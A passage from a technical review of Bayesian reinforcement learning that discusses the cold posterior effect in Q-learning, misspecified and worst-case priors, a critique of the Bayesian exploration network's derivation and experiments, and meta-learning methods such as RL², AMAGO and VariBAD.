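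The ensemble with random prior functions failed to learn the pole task, even when van der Vaart made those functions three and six times larger. Both ensembles used the benchmark's default settings, whereas van der Vaart raised SMC-DQN's σ from 0.1 to 1 for this task. Van der Vaart suspects that on Deep Sea the posterior wrongly generalises between squares, because they share network weights but have nothing else in common.

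Without the second round of sampling after target updates, the agent found the reward in Deep Sea later and less reliably. A version that ran ten separate Langevin-type chains never found it in five runs. Van der Vaart concludes that the chains cannot keep the networks diverse enough by themselves. However, the version with separate chains also gave each network its own targets, whereas SMC-DQN combines the targets of all ten, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sequential Monte Carlo.

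### Better results from a sharper posterior

If the prior and likelihood were right and the inference exact, altering the posterior should not improve predictions. Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers often do better with a posterior that is artificially sharpened by a temperature below 1:

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;\big[p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

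This is called the cold posterior effect. Applying a temperature *T* to a normal posterior keeps its centre but multiplies its standard deviation by √*T*, so a temperature of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to 32% of its original value. This is probably riskier in reinforcement learning, because an overconfident agent may stop exploring too early.

*Priors Matter*, which became chapter 4 of the dissertation, finds the same effect in Q-learning. The agent ran ten Langevin-type chains in parallel and followed one at a time. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1 on four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection, with 50 runs each. Colder agents scored higher on all four, including Breakout, where the researchers had tuned the settings at temperature 1. On Deep Sea, with 40 runs at each grid size, the agent at temperature 0 also solved the task more often than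 the one with the correct posterior.

At temperature 0 the agent still had ten ordinary networks, which differed because they started from different random weights. This variety was more useful than the additional variety from the assumed posterior. Because the differences between the networks still gave the agent a measure of uncertainty, the result does not show that an agent can explore without one.

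Part of the effect may simply come from a poor choice of scale. When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, lowering the temperature from 1 to *T* is the same as multiplying both standard deviations by √*T*. The tuned standard deviations were 1.679 for the prior and 0.56 for the likelihood, so the posterior at temperature 0.1 is the ordinary, untempered posterior that an agent would have with standard deviations of 0.53 for the prior and 0.18 for the likelihood. Both values were inside the range that van der Vaart and colleagues searched, so on Breakout their 90 trials missed a better setting of the same model. The rest of the effect would have to come from the shapes of the distributions or from the sampler.

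### Testing the assumptions

To test the likelihood, van der Vaart and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learning agents for 50 million steps and collected 8,192 temporal-difference errors from each. They fitted the mean and standard deviation of a normal and a logistic distribution to these errors, an advantage a learning agent does not have. They then compared each distribution with the errors using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test rejected both distributions on all 18 benchmarks in the dissertation's final count. The appendix calls the second distribution Laplace instead of logistic, but this discrepancy does not affect the result for the normal distribution.

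With 8,192 errors, the test can detect a gap of about one percentage point, so rejection alone does not show that the misfit matters. The histograms show that the errors on Breakout have a much sharper peak than the assumed normal distribution. The shapes also differ greatly between environments, even after rescaling, so no single alternative would fit them all.

Van der Vaart and colleagues then trained agents with a likelihood fitted to the errors of an already trained agent in the same game. Over 10 runs per game, the agent at temperature 1 beat the one at temperature 0 on three games, and neither learned anything on Asterix. They conclude that a realistic likelihood closes the cold posterior gap. But both agents did far worse than with a normal likelihood, so the gap closed mainly because the cold agent got worse. The likelihood also determines the training loss, and a sharply peaked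 one produces huge gradients early in training, when the errors are still large.

Changing the prior worked better. The weights of trained networks, pooled over 18 environments, had heavier tails than a normal distribution and were closer to a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as *e*^(−|*w*|/*c*) for a constant *c*. A Laplace distribution produces weights more than four standard deviations from zero about 55 times as often as a normal distribution with the same variance. Pooling could explain some of the heaviness of the tails, because a mixture of normal distributions with different widths also has heavy tails.

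At temperature 1, the agent scored significantly higher over 30 runs with a Laplace prior than with a normal prior, even though the settings had been tuned for the normal prior. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained outside MinAtar raised scores further, and the agent nearly matched its non-Bayesian counterpart on Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix. Neither prior made the Bayesian agent clearly better than the non-Bayesian one, and neither made much difference at temperature 0.

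The prior may matter less with other inference methods. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared four families of priors on three image datasets, using seven inference methods and three runs per setting. The results varied greatly with the inference method but little with the family of priors. Methods that fit an independent normal distribution to each weight showed a strong cold posterior effect, while ensembles whose members repel each other in weight space showed little. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used a sampling method similar to van der Vaart's, found a benefit from heavy-tailed priors. A crude approximation of the posterior may hide differences between priors that a better one would reveal.

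Wrong assumptions are also an incomplete explanation. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it does not fit the data closely enough. A wrong prior or likelihood can cause underfitting, but it can also cause overfitting, which cooling would not help.

Such agents are Bayesian in how they combine a prior with data, but this does not mean that their uncertainty reflects a reasonable belief about the environment. Their likelihood fails every test, and their prior contains little information about any environment. Even a policy that was exactly Bayes-optimal under these assumptions would not necessarily perform well. Van der Vaart concludes that Bayesian model-free agents rarely have an advantage over non-Bayesian ones, and suggests that the Bayesian approach may work better with model-based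 methods, where the MDP itself supplies the likelihood.

### How much a wrong prior costs

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove how much reward a wrong prior can cost in a bandit with *H* steps. Their main example is posterior sampling, where the agent draws one environment from its posterior at each step and takes the best action for it. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the arms' average rewards differ by at most *B*, the wrong prior lowers the expected total reward by at most

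$$2H^2\varepsilon B.$$

The proof shows that the two posteriors differ by at most 2ε at any step, on average over what the agent observes. Agents with the right and the wrong prior therefore choose differently with probability at most 2ε at each step, and the probability that they do so at least once in *H* steps is at most 2*H*ε. Once they have diverged, the loss is at most *HB*. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about *H*²ε/2, so the worst-case loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

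A Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive to a wrong prior than posterior sampling is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one prior with the other changes the expected return of any fixed policy by at most ε*H*. The agent's policy is the best one for the wrong prior, so it can fall short of the best policy for the true prior by at most 2ε*H*. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, that bound is 0.2, compared with 20 for posterior sampling. The 2ε*H* bound does not apply to posterior sampling because it does not maximise the expected return under its own prior.

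Neither bound is much use for a prior over network weights. If the true prior allows only two environments, as in the tiger problem, a continuous prior over Q-functions gives zero probability to the two correct ones. The distance ε is then 1, and both bounds exceed the largest possible loss.

An experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues shows that a useful prior has to include the correlations between actions' payoffs as well as their averages. It used a six-armed bandit with ten steps per episode, in which the arms formed two groups with strongly correlated payoffs. An agent that learned both the average payoffs and the correlations from 5,000 earlier episodes did nearly as well as one that knew the true prior, while an agent that learned only the averages levelled off well below that. Independent priors on weights also fail to encode these correlations.

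### Planning for the worst prior

A designer with no basis for choosing a prior can look for one that makes the problem as hard as possible. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) treat this as a game in which nature picks the prior and the agent picks a policy, neither seeing the other's choice. Nature maximises the agent's expected regret rather than minimising its reward, because minimising reward would lead nature to choose environments where every reward is zero. With a finite set of MDPs and a finite horizon, the game has a value, meaning that the lowest regret the agent can guarantee equals the highest regret nature can force.

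In the tiger problem, the worst prior gives each side probability 1/2. An agent that is sure of the tiger's position has no regret, but under this prior the Bayes-optimal agent has a regret of 38, because it earns that much less on average than it would if it knew the position. Its policy treats the two sides alike, so it earns 61.9 on average wherever the tiger is, and no policy can guarantee a higher average.

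The worst prior can differ from the uniform prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues searched among Beta priors for a bandit problem with two arms, yes-or-no payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. The worst was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which puts slightly more probability near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the worst prior concentrates more around 1/2.

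They also tested the resulting policies. With 16 candidate MDPs and five steps, the policy designed for the worst case had a much lower maximum regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. For MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, they could only approximate the solution, but their policy was still the most robust across six priors.

Planning with the worst prior is not always enough, because several policies may be equally good under that prior yet perform very differently in particular environments. In one example with two MDPs, the agent had to choose at random between two such policies, with probabilities that made its expected regret the same in both environments.

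## Training a history-dependent Q-network on the Bayesian Bellman error

The Bayesian exploration network (BEN) trains a neural Q-function on the Bayesian Bellman equation. Fellows and colleagues present it as a first step towards Bayes-optimal learning without a model of the environment. BEN has three neural networks. The first estimates Q-values from the history, the second models the randomness in the training targets, and the third represents the agent's uncertainty about the second. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value and gets no exploration bonus, so it explores only if its Q-values include the benefit of learning.

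### From a history to a distribution over targets

The Q-network is recurrent, so it processes the history one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At each step it combines the hidden state with the latest reward, the current state and an action, and outputs a Q-value and a new hidden state. In the tiger problem, the hidden state must track the lead. Opening the right door is worth 84.6 after the hints "left, left" and −155 after "right, left". A network that received only the latest hint would have to output the same value in both cases.

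The second network, which the paper calls the aleatoric network, is the normalising flow that models the targets. It computes a target *b* = *B*(*z*, *q*, φ), where *z* is a standard normal random number, *q* is the Q-value and φ stands for the flow's weights. For given *q* and φ, each target corresponds to exactly one *z*, so the density of a target follows from the density of *z*:

$$p(b\mid q,\phi)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial b}\right|,\qquad z=B^{-1}(b,q,\phi)$$

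If *B* is 60 + 10*z*, the targets are normal with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A target of 75 corresponds to *z* = 1.5, and its density is 0.13/10 = 0.013. A nonlinear function can produce a skewed distribution or one with two peaks, such as peaks at the targets 100 and −410 for opening one of the tiger's doors.

In the main text of the paper, the flow's only information about the history and the action is *q*. Fellows and colleagues argue that this reduces the number of weights the agent has to be uncertain about, because the Bellman operator acts on the Q-function. However, the operator's output depends on the Q-function's values at the next step, which the current Q-value does not determine. Suppose there is one state and two actions, which pay 10 and 0, and the agent has tried each equally often. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 100 and 90. If the Q-network gives both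 actions the value 50, the targets are 55 and 45. A flow that receives only 50 must make the same prediction for both actions, so it predicts an average target of 50. The Q-network then matches its predicted target exactly, although both values are wrong.

The appendix describes a different design, in which the flow also receives the hidden state. This removes the false solution as long as the hidden state identifies the history and the action. In the larger of the two experiments, the flow then receives 65 numbers from the Q-network instead of one.

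An earlier version of the paper also proves that the agent needs some model of randomness. If the second network doesn't include one, the posterior shrinks to the single φ with the smallest squared error on the observed targets. Training is then equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with a recurrent network and a target network, and the agent has no uncertainty left to explore.

The third network, the epistemic network, represents the posterior over φ. It is another normalising flow, with weights ψ, and it turns standard normal samples into a full set of weights for the second network. Each set is one hypothesis about how the targets are distributed. The agent trains ψ by variational inference, which brings the distribution of these sets close to the posterior.

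### The error that the Q-network minimises

For a history *h* and an action *a*, let *q* = *Q*_ω(*h*, *a*), where ω stands for the weights of the Q-network. The loss is the mean squared Bayesian Bellman error:

$$\text{MSBBE}(\omega)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\rho}\Big[\big(\mathbb E_{\phi,z}[B(z,q,\phi)]-q\big)^2\Big]$$

The inner average is over posterior draws of φ and over *z*, so it is the agent's predicted target. ρ can be any distribution that gives every action nonzero probability.

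Ordinary Q-learning compares a Q-value with the target the agent has just observed, so it updates only the action the agent took. BEN uses a predicted target instead, which it can compute for every action. In the tiger problem, an agent that has only listened can still train its values for the two doors. It has to do this to act well, since a single wrong door gives a reward of −500. But the agent has not observed any targets for the doors, so its predictions for them depend on the prior and on how the flow generalises from listening.

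The loss squares an average, which causes a problem for gradient descent. Its gradient for one action is

$$2\,\big(\mathbb E[b]-q\big)\,\nabla_\omega\big(\mathbb E[b]-q\big),$$

where *b* is short for *B*(*z*, *q*, φ). This is a product of two averages. If an algorithm estimates both from the same random draw, it minimises the average of (*b* − *q*)² instead, which also includes the variance of the target.

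Suppose an agent is equally likely to receive good news, after which its situation is worth 100, or bad news, after which it is worth 0. There is no reward or discounting before the news, so the correct value at that point is 50. Using the same draw twice still gives 50 before the news, but it gives 75 after good news and 25 after bad news, because moving the two later values towards each other reduces the variance. The agent would then underestimate how much its situation depends on the news. In problems like the tiger problem, this error can reduce the apparent value of information, because that value comes from choosing different actions after different observations.

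BEN avoids this by making two independent draws of φ and *z* and using one in each factor. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the gradient estimate is unbiased for the current approximate posterior. As in the 2021 work on Bayesian Bellman operators, the second draw requires only extra computation. But the product of two noisy numbers is also noisy, so learning may need small steps or many draws.

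The Q-value at a history can be wrong even when the error there is zero. Suppose the Q-network gives every history with one hint a value of 30, when the correct value is 69.9. The target for listening at the start is then −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26, so the Q-network has zero error there if its value for listening is 26, although the correct value is 61.9. To get this right, the Q-network must also satisfy the equation at every history that could follow.

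During a single run, the agent observes only one of these histories. If the first hint is "left", the run provides no training data from histories that start with "right". The agent can learn about them from earlier episodes or simulations, or the network can generalise from similar histories. Fellows and colleagues write that an agent only needs the correct Q-values at the histories it observes. Those values are enough for choosing actions, but calculating them requires the values at histories the agent has not observed.

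### Two nested problems and two learning speeds

The posterior depends on the Q-network, because the Q-network helps produce the targets. If it raises its value for a one-hint history from 50 to 69.9, the target for having listened at the start rises from 44 to 61.9, although the agent has observed nothing new. The posterior then has to fit the new number. Fellows and colleagues therefore state the training problem as one minimisation inside another:

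$$\omega^*\in\arg\min_\omega \text{MSBBE}\big(\omega;\psi^*(\omega)\big),\qquad \psi^*(\omega)\in\arg\min_\psi \mathcal L(\psi;\omega)$$

Here 𝓛 measures how badly the third network's distribution matches the posterior for the current targets. Solving this fully after every observation would be far too slow, so BEN solves it only partially:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and adds the reward and the next state to its history.
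2. It runs the Q-network through the history from the beginning, calculating a target at each step. After each one, it takes a gradient step on ψ with ω fixed.
3. At the end of the history, it takes one gradient step on ω to reduce the Bellman error.
4. It repeats the second and third steps a set number of times before acting again.

The Q-network therefore changes slowly while the posterior adjusts to its targets, as in the two-speed updates of the 2021 algorithm. The theory requires a much smaller step size for the Q-network's parameters ω than for the posterior's parameters ψ. In the larger experiment, however, Fellows and colleagues set both learning rates to 0.0001, so the posterior learned faster only because it took more steps.

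The gradient step on ω also treats ψ as fixed, so it does not follow the full gradient of the nested problem. Updating ω and ψ at different speeds does not by itself guarantee convergence, as the earlier example with a single weight showed.

Processing the whole history takes longer as it grows. In an episode of 245 steps, one pass after every observation adds up to 30,135 steps of the recurrent network. Fellows and colleagues suggest starting from a later point once the history becomes too long. This limits the computation but can discard evidence. If the hints are "left, left, right", left leads by one, but if the agent drops the first two hints, right leads by one.

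The paper states that BEN learns a true Bayes-optimal policy in the limit of complete optimisation. That claim relies on Theorem 3.2, but the tiger problem is a counterexample to the theorem, and more computation would not fix this.

### Training before the first action

BEN can start training before it has any data by using the prior in place of the posterior. The algorithm draws two sets of flow weights from the prior and moves the Q-values at the starting state towards the predicted targets. Fellows and colleagues reason that the Bayesian Bellman equation will then hold approximately from the beginning, and that a single new observation should not change its solution much.

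With a generic prior, however, this step adds no knowledge of the environment. Under BEN's normal prior for the flow's weights, the average output contains no information about which actions earn rewards, so the Q-network would learn to match the outputs of random networks.

The second kind of pre-training is more informative. The designer lists states and actions whose consequences are known, or can be simulated for each environment in the prior. The algorithm draws two environments, simulates a transition in each from the same state and action, and uses one transition in each factor of the gradient. For these states and actions, BEN learns from simulated transitions, as a model-based method would.

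Fellows and colleagues object to methods trained on many sampled environments because the designer must be able to sample environments from the prior, which they consider unrealistic for most real problems. BEN does not need a complete simulator, and its demonstrations can come from related environments that do not exactly match the real one. But its strongest result, in a single episode, came after pre-training on simulated environments, so the objection partly applies to that experiment.

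### A missing term in the posterior objective

The formula for fitting the posterior contains an error that matters if the experiments used it as printed. Variational inference minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For an approximate posterior *p*_ψ, this is

$$\mathbb E_{\phi\sim p_\psi}\big[\log p_\psi(\phi)-\log p(\mathcal D\mid\phi)-\log p(\phi)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

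The last two terms in the brackets favour weights that fit the data and the prior. The first term favours a spread-out distribution, because the term's average is lower when the distribution is wider.

The third network produces φ = *t*_ψ(*z*) from a list of normal numbers *z*. If the function *t*_ψ stretches volumes near *z* by some factor, the density of φ is the density of *z* divided by that factor. The first term is therefore

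$$\log p_\psi(\phi)=\log p(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial t_\psi(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

In Appendix C.2, Fellows and colleagues set the determinant to 1, arguing that applying *t*_ψ and then its inverse returns the starting point. The two maps together leave volumes unchanged, but the formula requires the determinant of one map alone. With the determinant set to 1, the first term no longer depends on ψ, so they drop it from the objective.

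The remainder is the average of −log *p*(𝓓 | φ) − log *p*(φ), which is lowest when every draw of φ is the most probable one. Minimising it fully would therefore collapse the posterior to a single point, however little data the agent had. The paper does not mention this consequence, which follows from reworking the derivation.

The earlier example of an unknown value with a standard normal prior and four measurements shows the effect. Let the third network be *t*(*z*) = *m* + *sz*, so that *s* is the standard deviation of its draws. Apart from constants and terms that depend only on *m*, the two objectives are

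$$\text{correct: }\ \tfrac52 s^2-\log s,\qquad\qquad \text{as printed: }\ \tfrac52 s^2.$$

The first is lowest at the correct value, *s* = 1/√5 (about 0.45), and the second at *s* = 0. Starting from *s* = 1 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent on the printed objective brings *s* to about 0.44 after 16 steps and 0.006 after 100. An agent that takes only a few steps would still have some uncertainty, but the amount would depend on the number and size of the steps as well as on the data.

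The harm done by replacing the posterior with its peak depends on the problem. The Q-network uses only the average prediction over the posterior, and the replacement does not change that average if the predictions are linear in φ and the posterior is symmetric around its peak. But in the tiger problem, an agent whose posterior contained only one of the two environments would be certain of the tiger's position before hearing any hint. It would value opening the supposedly safe door at 100 and open it at once, although the true average value of doing so is −155.

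The same formula also mistakenly uses *e*^(−*z*²) instead of *e*^(−*z*²/2) for the density of the normal variable behind each target. When the agent fits the flow to a large set of normally distributed targets, the flow's variance is therefore twice as large as it should be. Its average is still correct in that case, but not when the distribution is skewed. For the earlier target 9*e*^*s′*, where *s′* is a standard normal variable, a flow of the same form would predict an average of 24.5 instead of 14.8.

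The flow in the experiments does not fit the printed formula exactly either. It starts from two random numbers and discards a dimension to produce one target, so a target no longer corresponds to a single starting point. Computing the density would then require integrating over the discarded dimension or approximating that integral.

Fellows and colleagues posted four versions of the preprint between August 2023 and June 2024, and describe the last as correcting typographical errors and clarifying the proof of Theorem 3.2. The determinant is missing from an earlier preprint, the conference paper and that last version. The preprint's page links to no code, so it is unclear whether the error affected the experiments. Software for normalising flows usually calculates the determinant automatically, so the code may have used the correct objective even though the appendix gives the wrong one.

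### The tiger test

BEN's results on the tiger problem cannot answer this question, because the test uses neither flow. Fellows and colleagues calculate the posterior over the two environments exactly and hard-code the distribution of targets, so they train only the recurrent Q-network. Its layers have 32 units, and it outputs one value for each of the three actions.

The experiment varies the number of gradient steps on the Bellman error after each observation, from 1 to 20. More steps make the agent's returns less variable and bring them closer to those of the Bayes-optimal policy, which they nearly match at 20 steps. This is evidence that a small recurrent network can approximate the Bayes-optimal values when trained on correct predictions, but not evidence that BEN can learn those predictions.

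The test's exact posterior uses hint probabilities of 0.85 and 0.1, so one hint raises the belief in the favoured position to 0.895 instead of 0.85. The two probabilities sum to only 0.95. The optimal plan is still to listen until one side leads by two hints, whether the missing 5% means that the agent sometimes hears nothing or that the two numbers need rescaling.

The figure in the paper shows the median total reward over 11 steps, with the 30th and 70th percentiles. These measures leave out the rare disasters that make the problem difficult. Hints are correct 85% of the time, so in 85% of runs an agent that always opens a door after one hint hears one hint and then collects the gold ten times, for a total of 99. In 72% of runs, the Bayes-optimal agent hears two correct hints and then collects the gold nine times, for a total of 88.

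| Policy | 30th percentile | Median | 70th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open after one hint | 99 | 99 | 99 | 22.5 |
| Open at a lead of two | 88 | 88 | 88 | 65 |

The worse policy looks better on all three measures in the figure. A curve close to the Bayes-optimal one still suggests that BEN usually waits for a second hint, since an agent that did not wait would have a visibly different curve. But the figure shows little about what BEN does when the first two hints disagree, which happens about a quarter of the time.

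### Search and rescue on a grid

The larger experiment does use the flows. The agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid surrounded by 28 doors, with four victims and eight hazards behind some of them. Opening a victim's door gives a reward of 10 once, and opening a hazard's door gives −100 every time. Listening gives −1, and moving gives 0. If each victim and hazard has its own door, there are about 15 billion possible arrangements, so the agent cannot list them all as it can in the tiger problem.

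When the agent listens, it gets one noisy reading for each victim and hazard, which is stronger the closer that object is:

$$\text{reading}=\exp\left(-\frac{\text{distance}^2}{7}+\text{noise}\right)$$

The agent starts in the centre of the grid, where a reading carries no information about which side an object is on, because the four sides are symmetric. The agent has to move, listen again and combine the readings, so it needs memory.

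The number of rescues alone is a poor measure of success. Four rescues give a total reward of 40, before the penalty for listening, but an agent that also hits a single hazard ends up with less than the 0 it would get by never listening or opening a door. Opening a door at random gives an average reward of −27.1.

Fellows and colleagues ran three tests on this grid. In the first two, the agent played many episodes of 245 steps, and each episode had a new random arrangement. At the start of each episode, BEN reset its posterior to the prior but kept the weights of its Q-network. In the third test, the agent had only one episode.

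| Test | Knowledge before the test | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many episodes, no prior knowledge | None | Recurrent PPO and BootDQN+prior | BEN succeeded; BootDQN+prior beat PPO but did not learn to listen |
| Many episodes, weak prior | How movement works and the average reward for a random door | None | BEN rescued all the victims in later episodes (20 runs) |
| One episode, strong prior | Simulations of related grids, including the effect of listening | BEN without history | About equal numbers of rescues; BEN hit about a tenth as many hazards (7 runs) |

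BootDQN+prior is the ensemble of Q-networks with fixed random prior functions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that trains a policy directly on its recent experience, without a posterior. Its recurrent version can retain information from earlier readings.

In this test, recurrent PPO, like a Bayes-optimal agent, can base its actions on the history, and it is trained to maximise the average return over randomly drawn environments. The comparison covers 100,000 steps, or about 408 episodes, and PPO often needs much more experience. Its failure is evidence that BEN learns faster here, but PPO might learn to listen with more training.

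A simpler explanation for the failure of BootDQN+prior is that its Q-networks receive only the current state, which includes the latest reading but not earlier ones. Adding memory could help BootDQN+prior even without the Bayesian Bellman error. The experiment does not separate the effect of memory from the effect of drawing one Q-function and following it for an episode.

The variant of BEN without history isolates the effect of memory better, because the rest of the algorithm is the same. Both versions rescued similar numbers of victims, but the variant hit about ten times as many hazards. Fellows and colleagues present the variant as an ideal version of the QMDP approximation, but by their own definitions it is an example of the mean-model approximation, because its Q-network receives only states and actions and minimises the Bayesian Bellman error. The QMDP approximation, which this experiment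 did not test, would use the full history to calculate the posterior and then average the Q-values of the known environments.

The main text states that BEN rescued all the victims and avoided all the hazards in the single episode. But the appendix reports that the variant hit ten times as many hazards as BEN, which implies that BEN hit some. Each hazard carries a penalty of −100, so even an average of one per run would outweigh all the rescues.

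The most useful missing comparison is a recurrent Q-network with the same pre-training and number of gradient steps, but trained on ordinary temporal-difference errors. It would have BEN's memory without its posterior. If it performed as well as BEN, memory and pre-training would explain BEN's success. This grid also lacks a Bayes-optimal benchmark, so BEN's good results do not show how close it came to the optimum.

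Keeping the Q-network's weights between episodes also makes the agent less Bayesian. The weights store a single estimate of what the episodes have in common, such as how readings depend on distance. A fully Bayesian agent would keep a posterior over these shared facts and consider which early experiments would help most in later episodes. Fellows and colleagues criticise VariBAD, a method that learns from many related environments, for relying on single estimates of some of its unknowns.

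Two further experiments varied BEN in the single-episode test. In the first, less pre-training lowered the return, although a fairly small number of steps was enough for good performance. The second varied the number of layers in the flow that models the targets from one to four, and two layers gave the best return.

Fellows and colleagues interpret the result for the layers as a trade-off. In their view, one layer cannot represent the randomness of the targets well enough, while four layers allow so many hypotheses that the agent cannot learn to act well in the gradient steps it has. Four layers might work better with more gradient steps, in which case the difficulty would be optimisation rather than the size of the hypothesis space. Fellows and colleagues also take the result as support for modelling the targets' randomness carefully. A one-layer flow is already more flexible than a normal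 distribution, so a direct test would replace the flow with a normal distribution and change nothing else.

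## Training on environments sampled from the prior or the posterior

BEN needs an approximate posterior because it predicts its own training targets, but an agent that can practise in a simulator does not need one. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws an environment from the prior and keeps it fixed until the run ends. A network with memory chooses actions using only its history in that environment, and training adjusts its weights to increase the return. The next run starts with a new environment and an empty memory. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which practice in many environments prepares an agent to learn quickly in a new one.

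### Why the agent never has to compute a posterior

Suppose an agent practises 20,000 runs of the tiger problem and listens twice at the start of each. On average, 7,450 runs begin with two hints that the tiger is on the left. The hints are right in 7,225 of these runs and wrong in 225. If the agent then opens the right door and plays well afterwards, it gets 100 per run in the first group and −410 per run in the second. The average is 84.6, the same value that the Bayesian Bellman equation gives.

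Sorting the runs by history does the work of Bayes' rule here. Among runs with the same history, the share that come from a particular environment is that environment's posterior probability. A network that learns to predict the return *G* from the history and action, by minimising squared error, therefore learns

$$\mathbb E[G\mid h,a]=\sum_\phi P(\phi\mid h)\,\mathbb E[G\mid h,a,\phi].$$

The same holds for bootstrapped targets. If the network's target is *r* + γ max *Q*(*h′*, *a′*), the average target over all runs with the same history and action is the right-hand side of the Bayesian Bellman equation. The hints are part of the network's input, so the agent does not have to infer anything from the targets. Relying on that inference was the flaw in BEN's Theorem 3.2. The best history-dependent policy is Bayes-optimal for whatever distribution of environments the simulator draws from.

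This works only if the environment stays fixed during a run. If the simulator drew a new type for the sturdy-or-fragile machine before every step, earlier breakdowns would not help predict the next one, so memory would be useless. The agent would learn to run the machine slowly forever instead of first trying it at high speed.

The actions in the training data must also depend only on the history. Suppose the data came from a person who could see through the doors and always opened the safe one. Opening a door at the start would then have an average return of 100 in the data, although its expected return is −155 for an agent that does not know where the tiger is.

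Even when both conditions hold, training may not find the best policy. An untrained network tends to treat the two hints alike, so opening a door gives −155 on average, while listening forever gives −10, and the agent may learn to avoid the doors. Opening the right-hand door after one hint for the left is worth 23.5, but the agent can discover this only if it still tries the doors occasionally and its memory already distinguishes the hints. This may partly explain why recurrent PPO did not learn to listen in the comparison with BEN.

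### RL²

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network in this way. At each step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its memory across several episodes in the same environment and loses it when the environment changes. Training maximises the total discounted reward over the whole series of episodes, so a poor first episode can be worthwhile if it improves the later ones. The number of episodes in a series determines how much exploration is worthwhile.

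They first tested RL² on bandits with yes-or-no payoffs and a uniform prior for each arm. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits. UCB1 is a standard rule that picks the arm with the highest upper confidence limit.

| Arms and pulls | Posterior sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
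| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² could beat the Gittins index in the shorter trials because the index is exact only for an infinite horizon with discounting. In the largest trial, RL² did much worse than the index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins rule, and it performed as well as the rule. The network therefore had enough memory, and the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it had limited RL²'s performance. Imitation was safe here because the Gittins rule, like the network, uses only the history.

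They also tested random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, in episodes of ten steps. Over ten episodes, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for Kolter and Ng's exploration-bonus algorithm and 138.1 for posterior sampling. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and posterior sampling earned 1,939.5. Duan and colleagues suggest that having only ten episodes favours an agent that stops exploring early, because there is too little time to learn the whole MDP. They count 140 unknowns, but an MDP of this size has 50 average rewards and 450 free transition probabilities. Ten episodes provide only 100 transitions to estimate these 500 numbers.

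### Q-learning with long memory

The algorithm that trained RL² learns only from recent experience. Q-learning can also reuse old experience from a replay buffer, which matters when simulation takes a lot of compute. The policies that filled the buffer based their actions on the history, so the old data still meet the condition above.

*AMAGO* (2023) uses stored experience to train agents built on a single long-context Transformer, which can look back over a long sequence of steps. These agents are closely related to BEN, which also learns values that depend on the history. But an AMAGO-style agent learns from the outcomes of many practice runs, whereas BEN uses a posterior to predict targets, including targets for actions it has not tried. The BEN paper does not compare BEN with a recurrent Q-network trained on ordinary temporal-difference errors, which would be an agent of this kind.

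AMAGO can also relabel instructions afterwards, which helps when rewards are rare. If an agent fails to reach its goal but reaches another place, training can treat the episode as a successful attempt to reach that place. In an unknown environment, this relabeling can bias the value estimates. Suppose an agent has to find the gold, opens a door without listening, and finds the tiger. If training relabels every such failure as a successful search for the tiger, opening a door without listening will appear to succeed every time.

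Researchers disagree about how well sequence models and stored experience work together. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) argues that combining them directly causes a severe drop in performance, citing an earlier experiment. *AMAGO* reports a way to combine them that is stable and performs well. It also observes that very few of the benchmarks that academic groups can afford to run require an agent to adapt over thousands of steps, so good scores on them are weak evidence of long memory.

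### VariBAD's learned belief

In RL², the network learns what to remember without a separate training task for its memory. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) adds a second task that encourages the memory to represent a belief. It describes each environment by a short list of unknown numbers, *m*. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs a normal distribution over *m*. A decoder takes a draw of *m* and predicts the states and rewards of the whole run, including those still to come. The policy receives the current state together with the mean and standard deviation of the encoder's distribution.

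The encoder and decoder learn by maximising, at each step *t*,

$$\mathbb E_{m\sim q(m\mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\text{whole run}\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m\mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises changes in the belief from one step to the next. During training, the later part of the run has already been recorded, so the encoder can learn which early observations predict later ones. The agent needs the decoder only during training. VariBAD trained without the decoder and its objective reduces to RL².

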